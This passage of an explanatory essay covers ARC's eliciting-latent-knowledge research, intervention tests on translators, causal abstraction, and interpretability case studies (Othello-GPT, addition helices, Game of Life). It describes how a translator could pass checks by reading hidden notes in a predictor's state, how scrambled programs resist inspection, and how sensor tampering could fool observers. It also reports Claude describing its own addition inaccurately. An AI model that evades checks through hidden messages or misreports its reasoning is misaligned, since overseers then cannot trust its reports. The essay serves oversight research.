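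ARC objects that the compressor could itself simulate the human. It could work out what a person would believe and store only that, which might take less space than a description of what really happened. ARC isn't sure that this is computationally feasible, because the simplest method involves listing every possible world. It expects the best compressor in practice to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. The note could also survive if the translator hid it in details that the compressor has to keep because they affect the prediction. This is more likely if the translators and the compressor train together, because training would then reward them for passing messages.

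Demski points out that a translator that relies on notes will read the same part of the state whatever the question is, while a direct translator should read different parts for questions about the diamond and questions about the camera. Researchers could test for this by checking whether one small part of the state affects the answers to many unrelated questions. But the translator could vary the note's location, for example by choosing it according to details of the video, or spread the note over many parts of the state.

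We may not even be able to recognise such a translator by studying how it works. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly find out more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A scrambled human simulator would be harder to learn than an ordinary one, but it might still be easier to learn than a direct translator.

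All of these repairs make it harder to pass a note, and some might be enough for a particular model. But ARC was looking for a repair that rules out notes in general, and none of these does.

A more modest option is to use the test only as an audit after training. The translator would then have had no reward for learning to read notes, so an ordinary human simulator should fail. The researchers would have to avoid adjusting the translator until it passed, because that would gradually select for reading notes again. It would also still be hard to make a realistic change when the predictor's knowledge is scattered, so a direct translator might fail too.

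### What ARC did next

The Alignment Research Center moved to an approach that doesn't require editing the predictor's state. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this approach using the same vault. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. They then try to explain, based on the predictor's weights, why it predicts a diamond on camera in these cases. When the predictor predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, they check whether it does so for the same reason.

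For example, the diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber made a good copy. The normal explanation no longer applies, so the method should flag this case. The method doesn't require translating the predictor's state or asking about an imaginary theft, so there is no occasion for a note.

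One difficulty is that the diamond can appear safe for a new reason and still be safe. If the training cases contain no attempted robberies, a clever defence against a robber will also look abnormal. ARC suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but no longer because the diamond is there. Researchers could therefore look for the nearest common cause of the two readings.

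The more basic difficulty is to define "explanation" and then find explanations for large networks. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher's 2026 account, nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the idea is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is instead working on methods that use a network's weights to estimate how it will behave, without relying on samples of its behaviour. It hopes to use them to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. To deal with scrambled programs, it plans to watch structure form during training instead of trying to recover it from the finished network.

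Christiano has since returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives it a roughly 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano still expects explanations would help researchers train models on the causes of what they observe, such as the diamond being there, instead of on the observations themselves. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because it sees finding explanations at all as the main obstacle.

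### Has anybody tried the proposal?

No one seems to have published a test of the whole proposal on a real model, but researchers have tried parts of it. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations. They also used the decoder to control the other model. They chose a question and a desired answer, measured how far the decoder was from giving that answer, and used the error to work out how to change the other model. This is similar to step 3, but they judged success by the model's behaviour, such as the sentiment of its writing, rather than by asking the decoder what else had changed.

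Vitenko's experiment on reasoning has the same gap, because it measured what the model wrote next without asking the verbalizer about the new state. In Anthropic's study of whether Claude thinks it is being tested, the researchers read the explanations again after changing the state, but they derived the change from a pair of prompts, so it didn't depend on the translator's answers.

A full test would need a setting in which researchers know what is really happening. ARC suggests some for its work on anomaly detection. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid with two cameras and a pressure plate, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. Researchers could ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but every sensor reading is unchanged, then compare the translator's answers with the simulated world. ARC sees little reason to think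 that a human simulator would be easier to learn than a direct translator in such simple settings, so success there would be weak evidence about harder cases.

Building the bad translator on purpose might be more informative. Researchers could train one translator on the true state of the grid and another to simulate an onlooker and read notes, then see which repairs distinguish the two. They would also need to check that each change affects only what they intended. When Dingeto altered single claims in written explanations, edits that changed more than the intended claim could make the explanations look several times better grounded than they were.

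## What does the check assume about causes?

Even when the translator has no hidden notes, the theft test can fail a faithful translator or pass a false one. This can happen because the test compares a change inside the predictor with what a person expects from a change in the world, and that comparison is fair only if certain assumptions about causes hold. The tests on language models depend on most of the same assumptions, and they also assume that a network stores each concept along straight directions.

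### Setting a concept has to mean one thing

Researchers once studied how total cholesterol affects heart disease by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others to less. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk.

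Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give the example simple numbers. On an artificial scale, heart disease equals 2 × LDL − HDL, plus some random variation. LDL and HDL vary independently of each other and by similar amounts. The effect of raising the total by 1 then depends on the diet:

| What the diet does | Total cholesterol | Heart disease |
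|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL by 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Raises HDL by 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Raises each by 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

A model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease, fitted to people on no special diet, predicts +0.5 because people whose total is one unit higher have, on average, half a unit more of each kind of cholesterol. The prediction is right for the third diet and wrong for the other two.

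*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) describes the same problem in terms of equations. The total is by definition the sum of its components, so raising it requires changing at least one of them. The instruction "raise the total" doesn't specify which. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call this an ambiguous intervention.

Rubenstein and colleagues state a condition that rules out such cases. Let *X* be the variables of a detailed causal model and *Y* those of a simpler one. As in the definition of causal abstraction, which builds on this work, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The two models are consistent if

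P(τ(*X*) | do(*i*)) = P(*Y* | do(ω(*i*)))

for every intervention *i* that the detailed model allows, where "do(*i*)" means that somebody has carried out *i*. As before, it must not matter whether we translate before or after the intervention, except that the results are now probabilities.

Total cholesterol fails this condition. Setting LDL to 1 and HDL to 0 makes the total 1, and so does setting LDL to 0 and HDL to 1. Both interventions must therefore translate to "set the total to 1". But average heart disease is 2 in the first case and −1 in the second, and the simpler model can predict only one of these values.

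The condition also requires every intervention in the simpler model to match at least one in the detailed model, so that it can be carried out. Finally, ω must preserve order, which means that if one intervention adds a step to another, its translation must add to the other's translation. This fails, for example, if the simpler model contains only the sum of two quantities, the first of which is 1 unless an intervention changes it. Setting the second quantity to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model, but the two conflict in the simpler model because the sum can't be both 1 and 0.

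Sums and averages can still be good variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging works in a simple linear model if all the components have the same total effect. If LDL and HDL each raised heart disease by 2 per unit, it wouldn't matter which one a diet changed. Limiting the interventions can also help. If every available diet raised LDL and HDL equally, a model that used only total cholesterol would correctly predict each diet's effect.

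Like total cholesterol, many concepts that people look for in AI models can be changed in more than one way. Jørgensen and colleagues mention honesty, which developers could try to increase through several training procedures. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on interpretability, draws on the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's argument that the question "Does obesity cause death?" has no clear meaning until we specify how obesity would change and how quickly. The essay argues that no formal method can settle what it would mean to intervene on a model's truthfulness, so a person has to inspect examples and check that the variable means what the researcher thinks it means.

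"The diamond is gone" is ambiguous too. A robber might have carried it off or smashed it, and the answer to "Is the diamond intact?" depends on which. The smallest change to the predictor's state produces one of these possibilities, which may not be the one the person has in mind. To judge the translator fairly, the person should either make a more specific request or judge only answers that would be the same however the diamond disappeared.

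### Deciding in advance what counts

When a prediction fails, a researcher can always object that the experiment didn't carry out the right intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue between Sofia and Omar. Sofia believes that *A* causes *B*, so she predicts that if Omar sets *B* to 5, *A* will vary as usual. Omar does something that makes *B* equal 5, but *A* is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on *A* as well, and tells him to try again without disturbing *A*. Omar eventually finds a way to do this, and Sofia takes the result as proof that she was right.

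But she would have rejected any other result, so the experiment couldn't have shown her to be wrong even if *B* caused *A*. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when it has the predicted effect, every causal model that fits the ordinary data will pass. They also show that this circular rule follows from four requirements that each sound reasonable:

- An action that has exactly the effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
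- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

A researcher who blames every failed swap on a poor alignment is in Sofia's position. Researchers can avoid this by settling on an alignment before the test, so that copying certain coordinates counts as setting the variable, whatever the result.

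Another option is to count only the simplest action that sets the variable. The theft test's search for the smallest change resembles this rule, but the result can depend on how we measure simplicity. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, a person chooses at random among six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the person gains 1 at two of the places and loses 1 at the nearest. A model that predicts a gain two times in three for going left therefore fits the ordinary data. The model is right if the simplest way to go left is to choose randomly among the three places there, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always goes to the nearest place and loses.

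The theft test has the same weakness. It could select a different kind of theft depending on whether we count how many numbers change in the predictor's state or measure the total distance, so a translator might pass under one measure and fail under the other.

### The concept must be changeable on its own

A concept with a clear meaning may still be hard to change on its own, because networks often store several concepts across the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues define a broader class of interventions to deal with this. They show when these interventions act like ordinary ones on a new set of variables that can each be changed separately.

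To see what can go wrong, suppose a network reads reviews and uses two neurons to store the sentiment *s*, which is 1 for positive and −1 for negative, and the topic *t*, which is 1 for restaurants and −1 for films.

- *n*₁ = *s* + *t*
- *n*₂ = *s* − *t*

A positive restaurant review gives the two neurons values of (2, 0), and a negative one gives (0, −2). To change only the sentiment from positive to negative, a researcher has to lower both values by 2. Lowering only the first gives (0, 0), which stands for no sentiment and no topic.

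Now suppose the researcher has only positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. Their activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so they differ only along the first neuron. If the researcher labels this direction "sentiment", the label will be false, because moving along the direction also changes the topic. It will still pass every test on these reviews, because sentiment and topic always change together in them. A direct translator would correctly report both changes, but a person who had asked for a different sentiment would mark it wrong because the change in topic would seem unrelated.

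Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Position* (February 2026) that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires seeing one change while the other stays the same. They describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts and is mathematically guaranteed to recover them if the pairs differ in varied enough ways. If sentiment and topic always change together, the guarantee doesn't cover them separately. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few negative restaurant reviews might.

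Researchers can look for such side effects by also asking about things that should stay the same, as the test with facts about cities does. But we can't change one fact and keep everything else the same, so they first have to decide what should stay the same, and that requires knowledge of causes. Jørgensen and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis on what the world would be like if kangaroos had no tails. If their tracks in the sand stayed the same, something other than tails would have to make them. If their genes stayed the same, genes would have to work differently.

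In the SmartVault, removing the diamond should change the weight on the pedestal but not the colour of the walls. It is less obvious whether removing the diamond should also change the answer to "Did a robber come in?"

### The computation must run in the same direction as the causes

Finding out that something is true is different from making it true. Somebody who learns that the diamond is gone will suspect a robber. But an intervention in the strict sense changes where the diamond is without changing anything that happened earlier, so it gives no reason to suspect anyone.

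Suppose it rains on 20% of nights. The grass is wet in the morning after 90% of rainy nights and 10% of dry ones. Then

P(wet) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

P(rain | do(wet)) = 0.2

Seeing wet grass raises the probability that it rained last night from 20% to 69%. Wetting the grass with a hose leaves that probability at 20%, because the hose doesn't affect last night's weather.

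In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski points out that a predictor's computation may run in the same direction as the causes it describes or in the opposite direction. In a simulation, it runs in the same direction. For example, changing the air pressure in one place in a computer model of a hurricane has roughly the same consequences as in a real hurricane. A predictor that simulates the weather and the grass would compute whether it rains before whether the grass gets wet, so overwriting its grass variable wouldn't change its rain variable.

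Predictors often infer causes from effects. For example, a predictor might compute its rain variable from its grass variable. If we change the grass variable from dry to wet and recompute everything downstream, the probability of rain rises from about 3% to 69%. A direct translator will report 69%, which is what the predictor's state now implies. But a person who imagines somebody wetting the grass will expect 20% and mark the translator wrong.

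We could ask the person a different question, such as what they would conclude if they found the grass wet. The inferring predictor's translator would then pass, but the simulating predictor's translator would fail:

| Predictor | Rain after setting the grass to wet | If the person imagines wetting the grass (20%) | If the person imagines finding it wet (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates | 20% | Pass | Fail |
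| Infers | 69% | Fail | Pass |

Both translators are correct, so the person has to know how the predictor computes before choosing the question. This is hard to find out for a large network, and many predictors probably both infer and simulate. The SmartVault's predictor might use the first part of the video to infer where everything is, then simulate what happens next.

Some methods of inference don't run in a single direction. Demski's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with a guess about every variable and repeatedly revises each guess in light of the others. With no observation to hold the grass fixed, it would alternate between redrawing the rain given the grass and the grass given the rain. If we overwrite the grass as wet once, the chance of rain is 69% at the next redraw, about 46% at the one after, and eventually 20% again. A faithful translator's answer would then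 depend on when it read the state.

One solution is to change the causal model that the predictor reasons with, rather than its current conclusions. The Alignment Research Center notes that Demski's test makes most sense when the predictor literally performs inference in a Bayes net. A researcher could then delete the arrow from rain to grass, set the grass to wet and run the inference again. The probability of rain would be 20%, which is correct. Demski's own version of the test requires something similar, since the translator has to make the predictor reason as if the intervention had happened. But a neural network has no labelled arrows, so to find the right part to change, we would need to know how the network represents causes, which is the translation problem again.

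Another solution is to write a causal model of the reasoning instead of the weather. Its variables would be "the predictor thinks the grass is wet" and "the predictor thinks it rained", with an arrow from the first to the second. The inferring predictor would pass this test. Most tests on language models avoid the problem this way, because their causal models describe steps in a computation, such as finding the position of the correct answer. This works when researchers can guess the steps, but they may be unable to guess them for a predictor that uses physics nobody understands.

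### Dominoes and the meaning of "know"

The difference between finding out and making true also matters for what it means to say that a predictor knows something. Demski starts from a definition by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a person knows a claim if:

1. the claim is true
2. the person believes it
3. if it were not true, the person would not believe it
4. if it were true, the person would believe it.

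The last two conditions require the belief to track the truth. Demski thinks Nozick meant them as counterfactuals, but argues that reading them as conditional probabilities works better for eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a predictor sees somebody push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if we intervene to hold up the last domino, the predictor will still expect it to fall, because all its information comes from the start of the row. So if we read condition 3 as a claim about interventions, the predictor doesn't count as knowing that the last domino will fall.

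An invented example with 1,000 rows of dominoes shows how much the two readings can differ. In 600 rows, somebody pushes the first domino, and the last one falls in all but six, where a hidden gap stops the chain. In the other 400, nobody pushes anything and the last domino stays up. The predictor predicts a fall whenever it detects a push. Of the 406 rows where the last domino stays up, it wrongly predicts a fall in six, or about 1.5%, so its predictions are very accurate. But if we secretly glue down the last domino in all 600 rows with a push, the predictor is wrong in all of them.

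Demski combines conditions 3 and 4 into a single requirement, that the translator's answers correlate strongly with the facts. People also need this correlation to rely on the answers. On this view, intervening on the world is the wrong test of knowledge, since nobody expects a predictor to detect glue it can't observe.

This objection doesn't apply to the theft test, which changes what the predictor represents, whereas the glue changes the world without changing the predictor's representation of it. A direct translator should follow a change in that representation whether or not the predictor is right about the world. The theft test therefore examines the link between the predictor and the translator, while the correlation covers the whole chain from the world to the translator's answer.

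Nobody can measure the correlation in the cases that matter most. Demski warns that a high correlation in training may not last once the system is in use, and the human simulator is an example.

Demski also uses conditional probability to define what a correct translation would be. Take a probability distribution that covers both the events people ask about and every step of the predictor's computation. The translation of a particular run is then

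P(event | the record of the predictor's computation)

In the diamond example, this is the probability that the diamond is gone, given everything the predictor computed. The definition is an ideal that nobody could calculate directly, because it might require modelling a huge number of possible worlds. The answer may also go beyond what the predictor knows, because a reader with unlimited computing power could use the record to work out consequences that the predictor never did. Demski doesn't see how to build just the right amount of reasoning ability into the distribution.

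### What each kind of evidence can support

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses some requests:

| Level | Example | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
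| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the effect holds for new prompts |
| Counterfactual | On one harmful request that the model fulfilled, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that case | The same change would work on other requests |

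Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Many explanations also go beyond their evidence within a single level. For example, if replacing one component's activation is enough to make a model refuse, this doesn't show that the model needs that component to refuse, because another component might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether restoring a component brings the behaviour back and whether disrupting it removes the behaviour.

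To see how often researchers overstate their evidence, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply a higher level of evidence than the method provided. Typical examples are a probe result reported as what a model "encodes", or a swap reported as finding "the circuit" for a task. The figure depends on how such words are read, since many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information. It fell to 47.0% when Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that rested only on conventional wording. They say the study is about language and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

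They are stricter about counterfactuals than seems necessary for neural networks. In their example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". Would it have output "Rome" if the activation at layer 5 had come from "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps:

1. Use what happened to infer the hidden factors that influenced this particular case.
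2. Make the change.
3. Work out the result with the hidden factors held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that an ordinary swap carries out only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

The first step is essential in medicine. If a patient recovers after taking a drug, nobody can rerun the illness without it, and the patient's unknown characteristics affect what would have happened. By contrast, a researcher can record everything that determines a neural network's output: its weights, its input and any random numbers used to choose words. Running the same input again with one activation replaced therefore shows what that run would have produced. However, Joshi and colleagues list when a swap amounts to a true counterfactual as an open question.

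Whether a network's computation counts as a causal model depends on the definition. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* raises the worry that it may not, because causal models need random noise and the computation has none. But Geiger and colleagues define causal models without randomness, and their definition of an intervention works for such models.

Counterfactuals about human concepts are harder to check than counterfactuals about activations. For example, a researcher might claim that a model would have fulfilled a harmful request if it hadn't thought it was in a test. Replacing an activation shows exactly what the model would have done with the new activation, but this supports the claim only if the replacement removes the suspicion of a test and leaves everything else unchanged, including the model's tendency to refuse. The claim also needs "thinking it is in a test"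 to have one clear meaning.

Using the check to conclude what would have happened in the world also requires assuming that the model is right about how the world works. If a researcher removes the robber from the SmartVault predictor's state and the predictor then computes that the diamond stays on its pedestal, this shows what the predictor would have predicted without a robber. It doesn't show that the diamond would really have stayed there, because the predictor may be wrong about how the vault works.

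## What if the model and the human divide the world into different causes?

To check a translation by intervention, a person needs a list of variables to change, but the predictor may use different ones. Sometimes the two lists describe the same facts under different labels, and relabelling mostly solves the problem. In other cases, one side has variables that the other can't express. A faithful translator can then fail the check because its output makes no sense in the person's terms.

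### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without telling it that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

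They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, compared with about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. A slightly larger, non-linear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output changed for one chosen square. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation seems to be essentially non-linear.

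*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

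The new labels suit the task better because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A network that stores ownership can apply the same rule on every turn.

A little arithmetic shows why the first linear probes failed. Write 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", 1 for black's turn and −1 for white's turn, and 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

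colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can only add the owner and the turn with fixed weights, and no such sum has the right sign for all four combinations. A non-linear probe can compute their product, which gives the colour. The first team's probe was therefore probably converting ownership into colour, so the complexity was in that conversion rather than in the model's representation of the board.

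Interventions support the new labels. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method and 2.73 with no intervention.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of each probe's accuracy requires a model of the game. A simple classifier that used who had played on each square and when, but did not compute which discs had flipped, was right about 80% of the time. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap between the simple classifier and a perfect score.

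Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white seem like the obvious variables to a person looking at a board, and a researcher who tried only those might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board. Finding the better variables didn't take long in this case, but Othello is a game whose rules anyone can look up. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the original write-up, reports that the core work took about 20 hours.

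### New labels can change what an intervention does

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white without losing information. Geiger and colleagues call such a one-to-one relabelling of a causal model a *translation*, and show that it always preserves the effects of interventions if the interventions are relabelled too. The interventions need relabelling because changing one variable under the old labels may mean changing many under the new ones.

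Suppose it is black's turn and a certain square holds a black disc. A person asks what would happen if it were white's turn instead. In the person's causal model, the disc stays black and now belongs to the opponent. But suppose the network stores ownership and turn separately, and the intervention changes only the turn. The disc is still "mine", so a direct translator will now report that it is white, like every other disc that was black. The person will mark this wrong, although the translator has accurately described the altered state. To do what the person meant, the intervention has to change both the turn and the owner of every disc.

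Changing the colour of a single disc avoids this problem because it changes only that disc's owner. The published interventions are all of this kind, so their success doesn't show that a translation would also work for counterfactuals about whose turn it is.

People also update the board after each move, using the previous board and the discs that flipped. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT has a direction in its activations that represents which discs have just flipped, and that subtracting this direction changes its predictions as expected. But it can't build up the board one move at a time, because that would take about 60 layers and it has eight. If a person changes the board after move 20, they will expect the change to still affect the board at move 40. But the network might work out the board at move 40 from the list of moves, in which case the change would disappear.

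The network also doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, its legal moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Interventions on the board still worked here, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to find legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board. If so, a causal model in which the board is the only route from past moves to the next one would be incomplete, even though it passes most tests.

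The model may also merge boards that people would keep apart. According to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), later studies found Othello-GPT's representation of the board to be fragile, especially when two boards allow the same next moves. Training gives the model little direct reason to distinguish such boards at that point, but a person does distinguish them because their discs differ.

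Steering may not reveal which set of variables is right. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models that had learned more than one version of Othello, and trained a separate board probe for each version. Directions from one version's probe steered the model's predictions in another version nearly as well as directions from that version's own probe. This held even for two versions whose probe directions were only moderately similar. A successful intervention therefore leaves some doubt about exactly which directions the model uses.

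### Adding without carrying

Most people learn to add numbers one column at a time. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the one, and add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. The tests described earlier found little convincing evidence of a carried one in Llama-3.1-8B or other language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different account of how Llama, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B add numbers below 100.

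They began with the activations instead of a hypothesis about carrying. When they lined up GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, they found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as well as a part that grew steadily. They therefore modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

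Each pair of a cosine and a sine gives the position of a hand on a clock with *T* hours. Together with the steady part, the clocks trace out a shape like a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a helix. To add two numbers, the model can add their positions on each clock:

| Clock | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 6 | 9 | 5 |
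| 100 hours | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On the ten-hour clock, 6 plus 9 goes past the top and stops at 5. A person would then carry a one, but the ten-hour clock doesn't have to pass anything to another clock, because the 100-hour clock reaches 95 by itself.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the one the helix predicts for a different number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the new answer. In GPT-J, copying the real activation raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, and using the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Using the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that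 it would fit any data.

They also found that in GPT-J, a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

The combining step is the least certain. The network might use the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may add in more than one way. Models that process numbers one digit at a time must need something extra. The helix also did worse than the nine most variable directions on three other tasks, including whole-number division, so it isn't a complete account of how models represent numbers.

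In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reached a related conclusion about a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. Another computes the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a close enough estimate and the exact last digit leave only 95.

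The two accounts describe different models, but they are compatible. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the 100-hour clock, so a slightly noisy reading gives the number's approximate size. They are 36 degrees apart on the ten-hour clock, which makes the last digit easier to read exactly.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the one. That method is correct, and Claude's training data must contain it many times, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers traced. A person who judged explanations by how plausible they sound would prefer Claude's answer to a true explanation about estimates and last digits.

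An intervention based on the school method is also hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher wants a state in which 36 + 59 doesn't need a carry, and expects the answer to become 85. The numbers 85 and 95 have the same positions on the 2-, 5- and 10-hour clocks, so the intervention has to turn the 100-hour clock back by 36 degrees and reduce the steady part by ten. Subtracting ten for any other reason would require the same change. If the model answers 85, the researcher has found the representation of the total but hasn't shown that the model has a variable for the carry.

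The difference from human addition may be smaller than it looks. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. They suggest that the models use clocks because clocks give more accurate answers, which is also why people use digits instead of slide rules.

### Cells and gliders

In Othello and addition, people can learn the model's variables and use them. Christiano and colleagues describe a harder case using the Game of Life, a simulated world on a grid whose cells are either alive or dead. At each step:

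- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive
- every other cell is dead.

The predictor in their example has learned these rules. It considers many possible histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with what it has observed, and uses the rest to predict what comes next. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large squares of the grid. They have never heard of cells, and think in terms of objects:

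| Object | Size | Behaviour | Where people think it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | collisions between objects |
| Stable | varies | stays still | Active, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active, on 3% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally | Active, on 2% of steps |

Players of the Game of Life call the last object a glider. A direct translator can answer a question about gliders by adding the probabilities of every history in which the glider's pattern of cells appears at the right place and time. A human simulator works out which counts people would see, then infers what they would believe about objects.

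These two models differ in more than the names of their variables. "Active" covers every arrangement that people don't recognise, so a request to make a region Active doesn't specify a particular arrangement of cells. Two regions that people describe in the same way can develop differently. People attribute the difference to chance, but the cells follow deterministic rules. Some changes to the cells also don't correspond to any change in the objects.

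The theft test would go wrong here even with a perfect translator. Object A is a square of four live cells. Suppose a person asks for a state in which A is gone. One of the smallest changes that makes a direct translator report that A is gone is to kill a single cell. On the next step, the other three cells survive because each still has two live neighbours, and the dead cell comes alive again because it has three, so A returns.

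A direct translator will report that A was gone and then returned. But the person believes that an A can only come from something Active, and nothing Active was nearby, so they will mark the answer as implausible. A human simulator can't produce such an answer, because it reasons with the person's own rules. The test would therefore penalise the direct translator for reporting a fact that people in this world haven't discovered.

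Killing any cell in B, a row of three live cells, destroys B permanently, because the other two then have at most one live neighbour each and die too. The person has no variable that could explain why A recovers and B doesn't.

Large objects create another problem, because a direct translator has to store the whole pattern of cells for each kind of object. People can describe even a very large object in a few words, such as "moves in a straight line at speed 2". Christiano and colleagues argue that with large enough objects, a human simulator could be both simpler and faster than a direct translator. A penalty on complexity or computing time would then wrongly favour the human simulator.

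One proposed way to avoid this is to start with a weak predictor that a direct translator can easily handle, then improve the predictor and adjust the translator in small steps. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes for this idea but also described how it could fail. A predictor that reasons about gliders might begin to reason about cells as well, and average the two predictions. There may be no useful step between reasoning about gliders and reasoning about cells. Even while the predictor relies on cells only a little, the translator needs a complete new set of rules for them. If simulating a person is easier than learning those rules, training could produce a translator that translates the gliders faithfully but answers everything else as a person would.

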